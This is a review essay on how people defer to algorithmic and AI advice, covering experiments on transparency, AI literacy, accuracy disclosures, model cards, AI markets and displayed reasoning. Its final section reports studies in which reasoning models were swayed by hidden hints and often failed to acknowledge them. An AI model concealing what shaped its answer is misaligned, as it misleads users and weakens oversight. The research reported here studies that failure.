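If complexity makes a method look competent, people should defer to methods they can't follow. They might also defer to methods they wrongly think they can follow. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing they could get an explanation of an algorithm made people feel they understood it, even if they never opened the explanation. That feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

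Ostinelli and colleagues attribute the illusion to a feeling of empowerment. Knowing that an explanation is available gives people a sense of control, which they mistake for knowledge. In line with this, the effect depended partly on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively.

Extra reliance of this kind can't come from discernment, because people who read nothing have learned nothing about where the algorithm fails.

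Feeling that they understand a method doesn't always make people rely on it more, however. In the first Cologne experiment, people felt they understood the average best but relied on it least, perhaps because they understood it well enough to see what an average leaves out. The neural-network description increased their feeling of understanding by less, but reliance went up. Partial understanding may reassure people most, because it makes a method feel familiar without revealing its limits.

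At Tapestry, staff who overestimated their understanding overruled the algorithm more. This looks like the opposite result, but the difference may be that those staff had a method they could work through and a particular number to dispute, while people who haven't opened an explanation have neither. If so, a "How this works" link could increase reliance, while reading the explanation could reduce it. A company that measured only how many people used its advice would then get the best results if people saw the link but didn't open it.

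### Awe, and what happens when people learn more

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, propose that people are drawn to AI partly because it seems magical, and that knowing more about it makes it seem less magical. "AI literacy" here means factual knowledge about AI, which the researchers mostly measured with multiple-choice tests. "Receptivity" means being inclined to use AI or have it do things.

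Across seven studies, people who knew less about AI were usually more receptive to it. In a study of 234 undergraduates, for example, students who got ten more answers right on a 25-question test were, on average, about half a point less willing on a five-point scale to use a chatbot for written assignments. Most people expect the opposite pattern. When researchers surveyed 36 executives at a European insurance company, all of them said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

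The proposed explanation is that when AI does a task that seems to require human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny, people who don't know how AI works find this more magical, feel awe, and want to use it more. People who know how AI works can see how it might do the task by matching patterns, without a sense of humour.

Two results support this account over the idea that AI looks more competent to people who know less about it. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores rated AI as less capable and feared it more, but they also found it more magical and were more receptive to it. In another study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer a human or an AI for each of ten tasks. Some got tasks that seem to call for human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while others got tasks from the same fields that don't, such as checking the facts in a news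 report. On average, people with ten more correct answers on the test rated their preference for AI 1.2 points lower on a seven-point scale for the first kind of task and 0.8 points higher for the second.

An older study by Logg and colleagues fits this reversal. When people estimated someone's weight from a photograph, those who were better with numbers relied more on the algorithm's advice. Forecasting sales is also a numerical task, so awe seems an unlikely reason for people to follow a neural network in the Cologne experiment. Awe might matter more when a chatbot tells jokes or gives relationship advice.

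Seeing AI as magical also seems to explain only part of the link between literacy and receptivity. In the study that first tested this explanation, the statistical path through "magical" perceptions accounted for between about a tenth and a third of the link. Tully and colleagues also measured knowledge instead of teaching it, so people who knew more may have differed in other ways. Most of the studies asked what people would prefer, not whether they would follow a particular piece of advice.

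*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed data from a study that did ask about past use. Its 401 participants reported how often they used writing assistants such as ChatGPT and four other kinds of AI tool: image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. The link between higher literacy and lower use was strong for the other four kinds and much weaker for writing assistants. Between people with very low and very high literacy scores (two standard deviations below and above the mean), the estimated chance of never having used a given tool rose from 50% to 82% for the other four kinds, but only from 27% to 35% for writing assistants.

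The result for writing assistants wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis, but it became significant with the original study's control variables, so Inouzhe Valdes doesn't treat it as zero. The reanalysis suggests that people who know less about AI have tried more kinds of AI product, but gives much weaker evidence that they use chatbots more.

Careless answers might also contribute to this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will score badly on a test and will also claim to use products that hardly anyone uses. This would inflate the link most for the rarer tools, where it's strongest. But both sets of control variables included a general-knowledge test, which careless people would also do badly on, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

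Teaching people about AI is a better test of how knowledge affects deference. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave 36 Estonian high-school students one of two texts. Both introduced ChatGPT, but only one explained how it predicts text, where it fails and how to use it well. The students then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, with half the solutions wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

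| | Short introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Used right solutions | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Used wrong solutions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Difference | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

The full text made students reject more of the right solutions (p = 0.025), while the drop in their use of wrong ones could easily be due to chance. With so few students, we can't conclude that their discernment got worse, but there's no sign that it improved.

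A simpler explanation for this drop than lost awe is that the students had just read about ChatGPT's mistakes, which gave them a reason to doubt it in general but didn't help them identify the wrong solutions. Although the text covered ChatGPT's limitations, the students who read it didn't report knowing significantly more about them than the others did. Lost awe isn't an obvious explanation because maths puzzles don't seem to call for specially human qualities, so Tully and colleagues would expect knowledge to make people more receptive here, if anything.

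A longer course with practice produced better results. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged about 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice in checking answers and improving prompts. Two days later, these pupils and others who hadn't attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out important information, which usually led to a poor answer.

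Pupils from the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete prompts unchanged, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They used nearly as many of the complete prompts as the others did (74.4% and 79.2%). Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, and their final answers were modestly better.

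This looks more like discernment than general caution. However, the researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, and they excluded 27 pupils who attended it but missed the test. If those pupils were weaker or less interested, the results will overstate the workshop's benefit. Clerc and colleagues also taught the facts and the practice together, so we can't tell which helped. The practice seems more likely, because a text alone did so little for the Estonian students.

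Telling people to be suspicious doesn't seem to help. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

### Is it a mistake to defer to complexity?

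The explanations so far mostly concern feelings and impressions, but the type of method can also be evidence about its accuracy. Someone who doesn't know that demand is stable, for example, has some reason to doubt a plain average.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much doubt is reasonable. Suppose that a forecasting tool is either good or poor. Then

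$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{method})}{P(\text{poor} \mid \text{method})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{poor})} \times \frac{P(\text{method} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{method} \mid \text{poor})}$$

After someone learns the tool's method, the odds that the tool is good equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of how common that method is among good tools to how common it is among poor ones.

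Suppose a planner gives an unknown tool a 60% chance of being good, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The planner thinks that 20% of good tools and 50% of poor ones use a plain average. Hearing that the tool uses an average multiplies the odds by 0.4, lowering them to 0.6 to 1, or a 37.5% chance. If the planner thinks that 40% of good tools and 30% of poor ones use a neural network, hearing that the tool uses one would instead raise the original odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance.

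Now suppose that a good tool's forecast deserves a weight of 0.7 and a poor tool's a weight of 0.2. A planner who isn't sure which it is, and who wants to keep the average squared error as small as possible, should mix these two weights according to their probabilities. With a 60% chance that the tool is good, for example, the best weight is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. (This assumes that the forecast itself gives no further clue about the tool's quality.)

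| What the planner knows | Chance that the tool is good | Best weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the method | 60% | 0.50 |
| It's an average | 37.5% | 0.39 |
| It's a neural network | 67% | 0.53 |
| It's an average, and demand is stable | 60% | 0.50 |

In the last row, the planner knows that an average suits this kind of demand, so expects averages to be as common among good tools as among poor ones. Learning that the tool is an average therefore doesn't change how likely the planner thinks it is to be good.

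The first three weights are close to those in the first Cologne experiment (0.49, 0.37 and 0.56), but only because the example uses numbers that give this result. The example shows that a sensible person could have behaved as the participants did on average, not that the participants reasoned this way.

The Bayesian account does explain several other findings fairly easily. It predicts that the penalty for an average will disappear when people know that demand is stable, as it did in the second Cologne experiment. It allows for a plateau, because a method that seems more complex than necessary may still be accurate. It also predicts that the method will matter little to people who have better evidence of accuracy, which fits the bicycle-rental and flat-price experiments.

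The account can even explain some of the response to meaningless mathematics. If papers with equations tend to be more careful, a reader who can't follow an equation might reasonably count it in a paper's favour. Readers with technical training could see that Eriksson's equation was out of place, so they had no reason to do this. The other readers made a mistake, but mainly because Eriksson had added a misleading equation.

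It's much harder to see why "I'm happy to help!" should be evidence that a model will name the capital of Estonia correctly. The greeting increased reliance only slightly, but it shouldn't have affected someone who cared only about accuracy. The account also doesn't explain the illusion of understanding. A company's offer to explain its algorithm gives people no reason to think they understand it before reading the explanation, although the offer might be a sign of the company's confidence and therefore a reason to rely on the algorithm more.

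People who preferred AI despite thinking it less capable are another, smaller problem for the account. They stated a preference, and someone can enjoy using a tool without believing it's accurate. We would need to see them follow worse advice to know that awe had misled them.

Deferring to complexity is therefore reasonable when people know little else about a system and complex methods tend to be better at the task. It is a mistake if they keep deferring to complexity after learning how accurate the system is, or if their beliefs about which methods work are wrong. Those beliefs can also become outdated. Sellers who know that customers take complexity as a sign of quality have a reason to make poor tools complex, and once enough sellers do this, complexity is no longer evidence of quality.

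### An experiment to separate the explanations

Most of these explanations predict that a neural network will get more weight than an average, so repeating that comparison alone won't tell us which is right. A better experiment would keep the Cologne task, with the same forecasts under both descriptions, and randomly vary several other things:

| What varies | Explanation it tests | What should happen if the explanation is right |
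|---|---|---|
| Whether people learn the system's past error, which is the same for both methods | Bayesian reasoning | The gap between the two descriptions nearly disappears once people know the error |
| Whether people first read about firms that mostly use averages or firms that mostly use neural networks | Violated expectations | People rely less on whichever method they weren't led to expect |
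| Whether the description includes an irrelevant equation | Sign of competence | The equation raises rated competence and reliance, even when people know the error |
| Whether people expect to get an explanation after the task | Illusion of understanding | The promise raises felt understanding and reliance, although nobody has read anything |
| Whether people first work through a tiny neural network by hand | Awe | Awe and reliance on the neural network fall, even when people know the error |

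When an explanation is offered through a link, people who choose not to open it may differ from those who do. Promising the explanation for later avoids this problem because nobody can read it yet. The test of expectations works best among people who know the system's error, because what other firms use is some evidence of what works.

Some of the forecasts should also have errors that people could notice, such as leaving out a promotion they know about, so that the results show whether people can spot bad forecasts as well as how much they rely on the forecasts.

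The gap between the two descriptions was 19 points in the first Cologne experiment. If answers vary as much as they did there, the test of Bayesian reasoning would need about 210 people in each of four groups for an 80% chance of detecting that the gap had halved. The irrelevant equation may be harder to test. If its effect is only two points, the experiment would need roughly 2,400 people per group, unless each person sees both versions, as in the greeting experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

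## What do disclosures about capability, accuracy and training do?

The type of method a system uses is at best an indirect clue to how often it is right. An accuracy figure is direct evidence, so people ought to adjust their reliance more sensibly in response to it. Overall accuracy can help people decide whether to use a system and how much weight to give it, but it can't help them identify which answers are wrong, because the figure is the same for every answer.

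Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested how people respond to learning how accurate an AI adviser is. Their 545 American participants read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. For each of five transcripts, participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and then kept their own guess or switched to the AI's. The AI had been right on one, two or three of the five. About half the participants learned this number before deciding whether to switch.

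| | AI right on 1 of 5 | AI right on 2 of 5 | AI right on 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy not stated | 22% | 24% | 25% |
| Switched to the AI's guess, accuracy stated | 14% | 17% | 23% |
| Final guesses right, accuracy not stated | 26% | 38% | 48% |
| Final guesses right, accuracy stated | 25% | 44% | 46% |

(The switching rates are shares of all transcripts, including those where the person and the AI already agreed.)

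Participants who weren't told the AI's accuracy relied on all three versions about equally. They expected each version to be right about 60% of the time. Disclosing the accuracy figure reduced reliance on the two weaker versions and left reliance on the best about the same, so it changed behaviour only where it contradicted what people already believed.

The benefit for accuracy is less clear. People with the middling AI were significantly more accurate when they knew its record. With the weakest AI, final accuracy was practically the same whether or not people knew. Bhattacharya and colleagues stress that uninformed people lost five points of accuracy by consulting the weakest AI, while informed people lost none. But the uninformed group happened to start out about six points more accurate, so it had more right answers to lose.

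People also reacted too little. Picking a contestant at random gives the right answer a third of the time, so hardly anyone should switch to an AI that is right a fifth of the time. Informed participants still switched for 14% of transcripts. Their information was also unusually good, because it described the AI's record on the same five transcripts they were judging, while most accuracy figures come from earlier tests on other cases.

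### A figure needs something to compare it with

Many accuracy figures are harder to judge than a record of one in five, which is obviously poor. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) asked 288 Osaka University students to forecast stock prices 30 days ahead from one-year charts. Some learned that their algorithm's forecasts were off by 4.9% on average, and others that theirs were off by 18.4%. The students' own practice forecasts were off by about 8%, so one algorithm was better than they were and the other was much worse.

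A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much weight each algorithm deserved. If the two forecasters' errors are independent and neither forecaster tends to be too high or too low, the weight that minimizes the average squared error is

$$\text{ideal weight on advice} = \frac{(\text{person's typical error})^2}{(\text{person's typical error})^2 + (\text{algorithm's typical error})^2}$$

This comes to 0.73 for the better algorithm and 0.16 for the worse one. But the two forecasters' errors are probably correlated, because the same unpredictable price movements affect both. That makes the ideal weights more extreme, so the weight should have been above 0.73 for the better algorithm and below 0.16 for the worse one.

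| Average weight on advice | Better algorithm | Worse algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Practice, then own errors shown | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Practice, then own and algorithm's errors shown | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Rough ideal | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Students who hadn't practised moved their forecasts about halfway towards the algorithm's, whichever of the two algorithms it was. In both cases they rated their own forecasts as slightly less accurate than the algorithm's, so an average error of 18.4% evidently didn't seem bad to them. Once they had seen their own errors, they distinguished between the two algorithms.

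Practice made students rely much less on the worse algorithm, but no more on the better one, even after they learned that it was more accurate than they were. Perhaps they had expected to forecast worse than they did. They still relied on the worse algorithm too much, since doing so made their final forecasts less accurate than their first ones.

Even without practice, the accuracy figure had some effect when students had to submit either their own forecast or the algorithm's. They chose the better algorithm's forecast 62% of the time and the worse one's 48% of the time.

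The wording of an accuracy figure also affects trust. In the fake-review experiments of *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), stating a model's accuracy raised people's trust in its predictions even when that accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin toss. Explaining the percentage as a frequency almost removed this effect. This may partly explain why the figures worked fairly well in the lie-detection experiment, where participants read "one of the five sets" as well as "20%". But He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving reliance or the final decisions.

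### Stated accuracy and experience

People can also form their own view of a system's accuracy as they use it. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied how this view interacts with the accuracy people are told. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again, and could revise each answer after seeing a model's prediction. Some people read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others got no figure. All the figures were true, because the researchers had built a model with each accuracy. The four models made identical predictions on the 40 cases in the experiment.

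The stated figure affected how often people switched to the model's prediction. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of the first 20 cases. After that, the stated figure still had an effect, but a smaller one. In a second experiment, some people learned instead that the model had been right on only 55% of the first half, and after that the stated figure had at most a very small effect.

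This is roughly how a sensible person would behave. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer of 20 cases right about 13% of the time, so a result of 80% doesn't refute a claim of 90%. But such a model would get 11 or fewer right in less than one in 10,000 sets of 20, so a result of 55% leaves little reason to keep believing the claim.

Yin and colleagues also found signs that people compare the model's record with their own and trust it more if it did better, except when it fell far short of its stated accuracy. Exaggerating a useful system's accuracy may therefore lead people to rely on it less than they should. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that stated and observed accuracy each generally had more influence on whether people followed a model than the model's confidence in a particular answer did.

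*Outcome feedback* gives people the right answer after each decision. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared it with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants estimated the chance that speed-dating couples would want a second date, first alone and then after seeing an AI's estimate. Some saw a bar chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each couple whether the two had wanted a second date.

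Feedback increased the weight people gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts increased it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. The charts had no detectable effect on accuracy. Feedback reduced errors by 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and by only 0.05 in the second. The smaller reduction could be due to chance.

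People followed a good adviser more closely but improved surprisingly little. Ahn and colleagues point out that feedback also made people more erratic. The share of estimates that went beyond the AI's rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from the AI's estimate rose from 3% to 7%. They found that people who contradicted the AI had often just followed it on a case where their own first estimate was better.

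Going beyond the AI's estimate isn't always a mistake, however, especially when accuracy is measured by the average distance between estimate and outcome, as in the published results. Suppose a couple has a 70% chance of wanting a second date. An estimate of 70% will be off by 42 points on average, because the outcome is either 0 or 100. An estimate of 100% will be off by only 30. Participants' bonuses depended instead on squared error, which is lowest on average for an estimate of 70%. In the data, moderate overshooting was associated with lower errors.

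### Disclosing limits

A developer can also tell people where a system is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 people in the UK and an AI that judges from photographs whether a mole is likely to be melanoma. Before starting, one group saw no example predictions, a second saw examples where the AI was confident, a third saw examples where it was unsure, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer a great deal. Everyone then rated 15 predictions from 0 to 100 on how far they trusted each one and how accurate they thought it was.

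The examples made little difference, whether or not they were flattering. Disclosing the weakness changed the ratings of individual cases compared with showing no examples, but it brought them closer to the AI's real performance on only some measures. The ratings also didn't get closer with experience over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than the introduction they had read beforehand. Which set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of the performance measures differed between the sets, so the gap would vary even if everyone gave every case a rating of 70. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction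 a further 5.4%.

The experiment measured trust rather than reliance, since nobody had to make a diagnosis. The disclosed weakness would also have been hard to use. People who know that a small rotation can change the AI's answer have a reason to be cautious in general, but they can't tell from a single photograph whether rotating it slightly would change the answer.

Language models have a similar weakness that is easier to reveal case by case. They choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, but a chatbot normally displays only one. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability*, showed each of 19 people at a university a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten answers to the same question, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted. About half saw the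 single answer first. After each display, they filled in questionnaires on trust, workload and how human the model seemed. Their responses did not differ significantly between displays, but with so few people the study could easily have missed a real effect.

In interviews, some participants took agreement among the ten answers as a sign that the answers were right. One said that disagreement among answers to an obscure question would lower their trust, but also that varied answers made the model seem knowledgeable.

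Agreement among answers can also mislead people. One question was a puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. In a published set of ten answers, eight name Keira first, but she is the eldest in her family. Anyone who went with the majority would get it wrong, though a close reader would notice that several of the answers contradict themselves. Showing several answers is still promising, because disagreement varies by question and so could help people find mistakes. To find out whether it improves discernment, researchers would have to measure how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones, across many questions.

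### Capability claims and names

Most users never see an accuracy figure, but they do see a product's name and its maker's description. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) gave people different descriptions of the same travel-planning chatbot, saying it was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. Hired workers secretly wrote the chatbot's replies without knowing which description each participant had read.

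| Average rating (1–5) | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

The modest descriptions lowered expectations but led to better ratings afterwards. In a separate study, people were more eager to try a chatbot if its description suggested competence. A company that wants new users therefore has a reason to emphasize its chatbot's competence, even if doing so makes those users less likely to stay.

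Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge an experience against what they expected. The effect doesn't require disappointment. Even people who expected an executive or a professional found the chatbot more usable than they had predicted, but they were less pleasantly surprised than people with lower expectations.

These ratings measure satisfaction, which can differ a lot from reliance. Calling a driver-assistance system "Autopilot", for example, may suggest that the car drives itself, even when the driver has to keep watching the road. A driver could find such a system disappointing and still watch the road too little. The chatbot experiment couldn't detect this difference because its participants never had to catch a mistake.

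The Cologne design would also work for studying the effects of capability claims about AI models. Researchers could show everyone the same answers, some of them wrong, and vary only the model's stated name, size or score on a well-known test.

### Disclosing training

Information about training often comes packaged with other information, as it did in the neural-network description in Cologne.

A study by Kennedy and colleagues, which Yin and colleagues describe, did vary training data separately. People saw pairs of invented models for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime, and chose one from each pair. The models differed in accuracy, amount of training data, number of inputs and several other features. People's choices depended most on the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy. They less often considered how relevant the training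 data was or how transparent the model was.

This order of priorities is worrying. Once people know a model's accuracy on suitable test cases, knowing the amount of training data adds little, because any benefit from more data should already show up in the accuracy. The data's relevance still matters because it affects whether that accuracy will carry over to new cases. For example, if a model learned only from photographs of light skin, its test results may not apply to a patient with dark skin. A doctor who knew this could be more careful with that patient and rely on the model as usual with others. The doctor would be showing discernment, like a planner who learns from a list of inputs that a forecast leaves out a festival.

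The study asked people to choose between models on paper, though, not to rely on one, so it can't show whether people would follow a model's advice more closely after hearing that the model had learned from a million cases.

The skin-cancer study by Ventura and colleagues included a more specific kind of training disclosure. Each case came with a reliability score based on how closely the photograph resembled the AI's training data, so users didn't have to make that comparison themselves. Because every participant saw the score, the study can't show how much it helped.

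### A market with good and bad AIs

People often have to choose between systems before they can judge any system's answers. Economists have long studied markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Bad products, or "lemons", can then drive out good ones, because buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't see.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a small version of such a market for 330 people. Participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AIs, then learned whether the answer was right. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad, and a new set of ten appeared for every decision.

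Some participants saw only the AIs' names. Others also saw each AI's accuracy in outside tests. All the good AIs had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, whose test results didn't carry over to real use because their training data was poor. A final group, for whom nine of the ten AIs were bad, also saw a label for the quality of each AI's training data. With the score and the label together, they could identify the good AI with certainty.

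The first two rows below follow from the experiment's design, and the other two are results. The last row converts the published earnings into right answers, since each extra right answer earned 30 coins.

| | 3 of 10 bad | 6 of 10 bad | 9 of 10 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy of an AI picked at random | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| Expected accuracy of an AI picked from those with high scores | 81% | 65% | 34% |
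| Decisions handed to an AI, with or without scores | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| Extra right answers per ten decisions thanks to scores | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (not significant) |

Seeing the scores led people to choose bad AIs less often, so they got more answers right unless nearly all the AIs were bad. It didn't detectably change how often they handed a decision to an AI, so measuring only how often people relied on AI would not have shown this benefit.

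People were much worse at deciding whether to use an AI at all. The researchers expected participants to be right about 55% of the time on their own. On that assumption, participants should have handed over every decision when only three AIs were bad, but they handed over 60%. When nine were bad and participants couldn't identify the good one, they should have handed over none, but they handed over 33%.

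People who saw both labels almost always avoided the bad AIs and got about three more right answers per ten decisions than people who saw no labels. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although a system with 90% accuracy was available. As a result, they got about five fewer right answers in 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. This group had only 30 people, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the under-use was large.

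The labels in this experiment were more trustworthy than most real ones. No participant played a seller, so nobody could choose a flattering test or leave out a bad result. The data-quality label was also always right, and it's hard to see who could provide one like it for a real AI. The result for accuracy scores alone is therefore a better guide to how labels would work in practice. It showed that an incomplete label can help people choose between systems, as long as enough good systems are on offer.

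### Model cards and impact cards

Developers often put this information in a *model card*, a standard document on a model's uses, performance and limitations. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no test had yet shown conclusively whether such information is useful, or to whom. Later tests have mostly examined how well people understand model cards.

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, designed a short card on the risks and benefits of a particular use of AI. They gave 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public either the card or a full report, and asked them to write an email for or against a proposed system. People with the card worked faster and wrote better emails. This is good evidence that the card helps people argue about a system, but participants never received advice from the system, so the results aren't evidence about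 reliance.

Bogucka and colleagues also describe a study in which Bracamonte and colleagues tested short and long model cards with non-experts. The short version was easier to understand but made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A developer who judged a card by how much trust it created might therefore prefer the long version, even though people understood it less.

To test a card's effect on reliance, researchers could show it to some people and not others, then give everyone a mixture of right and wrong advice. Some of the wrong advice should come from a weakness that the card describes, such as blurred photographs. If readers rejected more of that advice than non-readers did and followed the rest as often, the card would have improved their discernment. The same test would work for system cards, the longer documents that AI developers publish about new models, though few users are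 likely to read one before asking a question. People who choose a system for a hospital or a company have more reason to read one, and the market experiment suggests that such information helps most when people are choosing between systems.

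## What happens when a language model shows its reasoning?

A system card describes a model once, before anyone uses it, whereas many chatbots show new reasoning with each answer. That reasoning could help a reader notice that a particular answer is wrong, but it could also serve as a fluent argument for whatever answer the model gave.

### What users see

Some language models, known as reasoning models, write out a long working text before they answer. This *reasoning trace* is part of the computation, because the model chooses each new word in light of all the text so far, including its own. Depending on the product, users may see:

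- the full trace, which DeepSeek R1 makes available
- a summary of the trace, which is apparently what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display, according to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*
- an explanation written after the answer to justify it.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which means people find the explanation understandable, and utility, which means it helps them with a task such as making a decision.

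Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to the one hinted at, they check whether its text mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested twelve reasoning models this way. Hints changed the answers of the most resistant model 20% of the time and those of the most suggestible model 45% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had swayed:

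| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of swayed answers |
|---|---|
| Trace and final answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answer would have learned about the hint a third of the time, compared with 88% for someone who also read the trace. The 88% is probably too high, because the researchers counted keyword references to the hint, and a trace can contain these without any indication that the hint decided the answer.

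Reasoning traces affect answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting hints into the traces of three models. Before the hints were inserted, the models included a certain expected item in over 99% of their responses. Afterwards, DeepSeek-R1 included it in 26% or 44% of responses, depending on the kind of hint, and the Qwen models in fewer than 15%. According to the paper's title, the models won't acknowledge this influence. A trace can therefore help cause an answer without fully explaining where the answer came from.

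Summaries and after-the-fact explanations are further removed from the model's computation than the reasoning trace is. A summary can leave out the one sentence that mentioned the hint, and an explanation can be written without using the trace at all. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations for R1's answers. It was instructed to explain why each answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. In 83% of cases, participants still said these explanations were helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for R1's own traces.

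The reasoning a model shows can help people judge its answer even when it doesn't reflect how the model reached that answer. For example, a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model reached it. An accurate record of bad reasoning, though, helps only readers who notice that the reasoning is bad. We therefore need experiments on how people use the reasoning they are shown, as well as tests of the models.

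### The false-trust experiment

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each participant saw R1's answers to eight questions, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

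The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One of these, the *dual explanation*, gave arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| After-the-fact explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
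| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness", and only the dual explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The table only partly supports these conclusions.

The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by 4. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Discernment, measured by the gap in the last column, was the same for the trace and the dual explanation, but people accepted fewer wrong answers with the dual explanation than with any other display.

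Whether traces or dual explanations are more useful depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with traces and 66% with dual explanations. Dual explanations would be more useful only if the AI were wrong about half the time or more, or if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

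All these differences are uncertain because each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgements. A rough calculation that treats the judgements as independent suggests that the dual explanation changed the gap by between −5 and +34 points, compared with showing only the answer. The range for the trace is nearly the same. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that any display improved discernment, or that one display was better than another.

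The paper's title is also slightly misleading. Palod and colleagues define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%, compared with 42% for the trace and 41% for the dual explanation.

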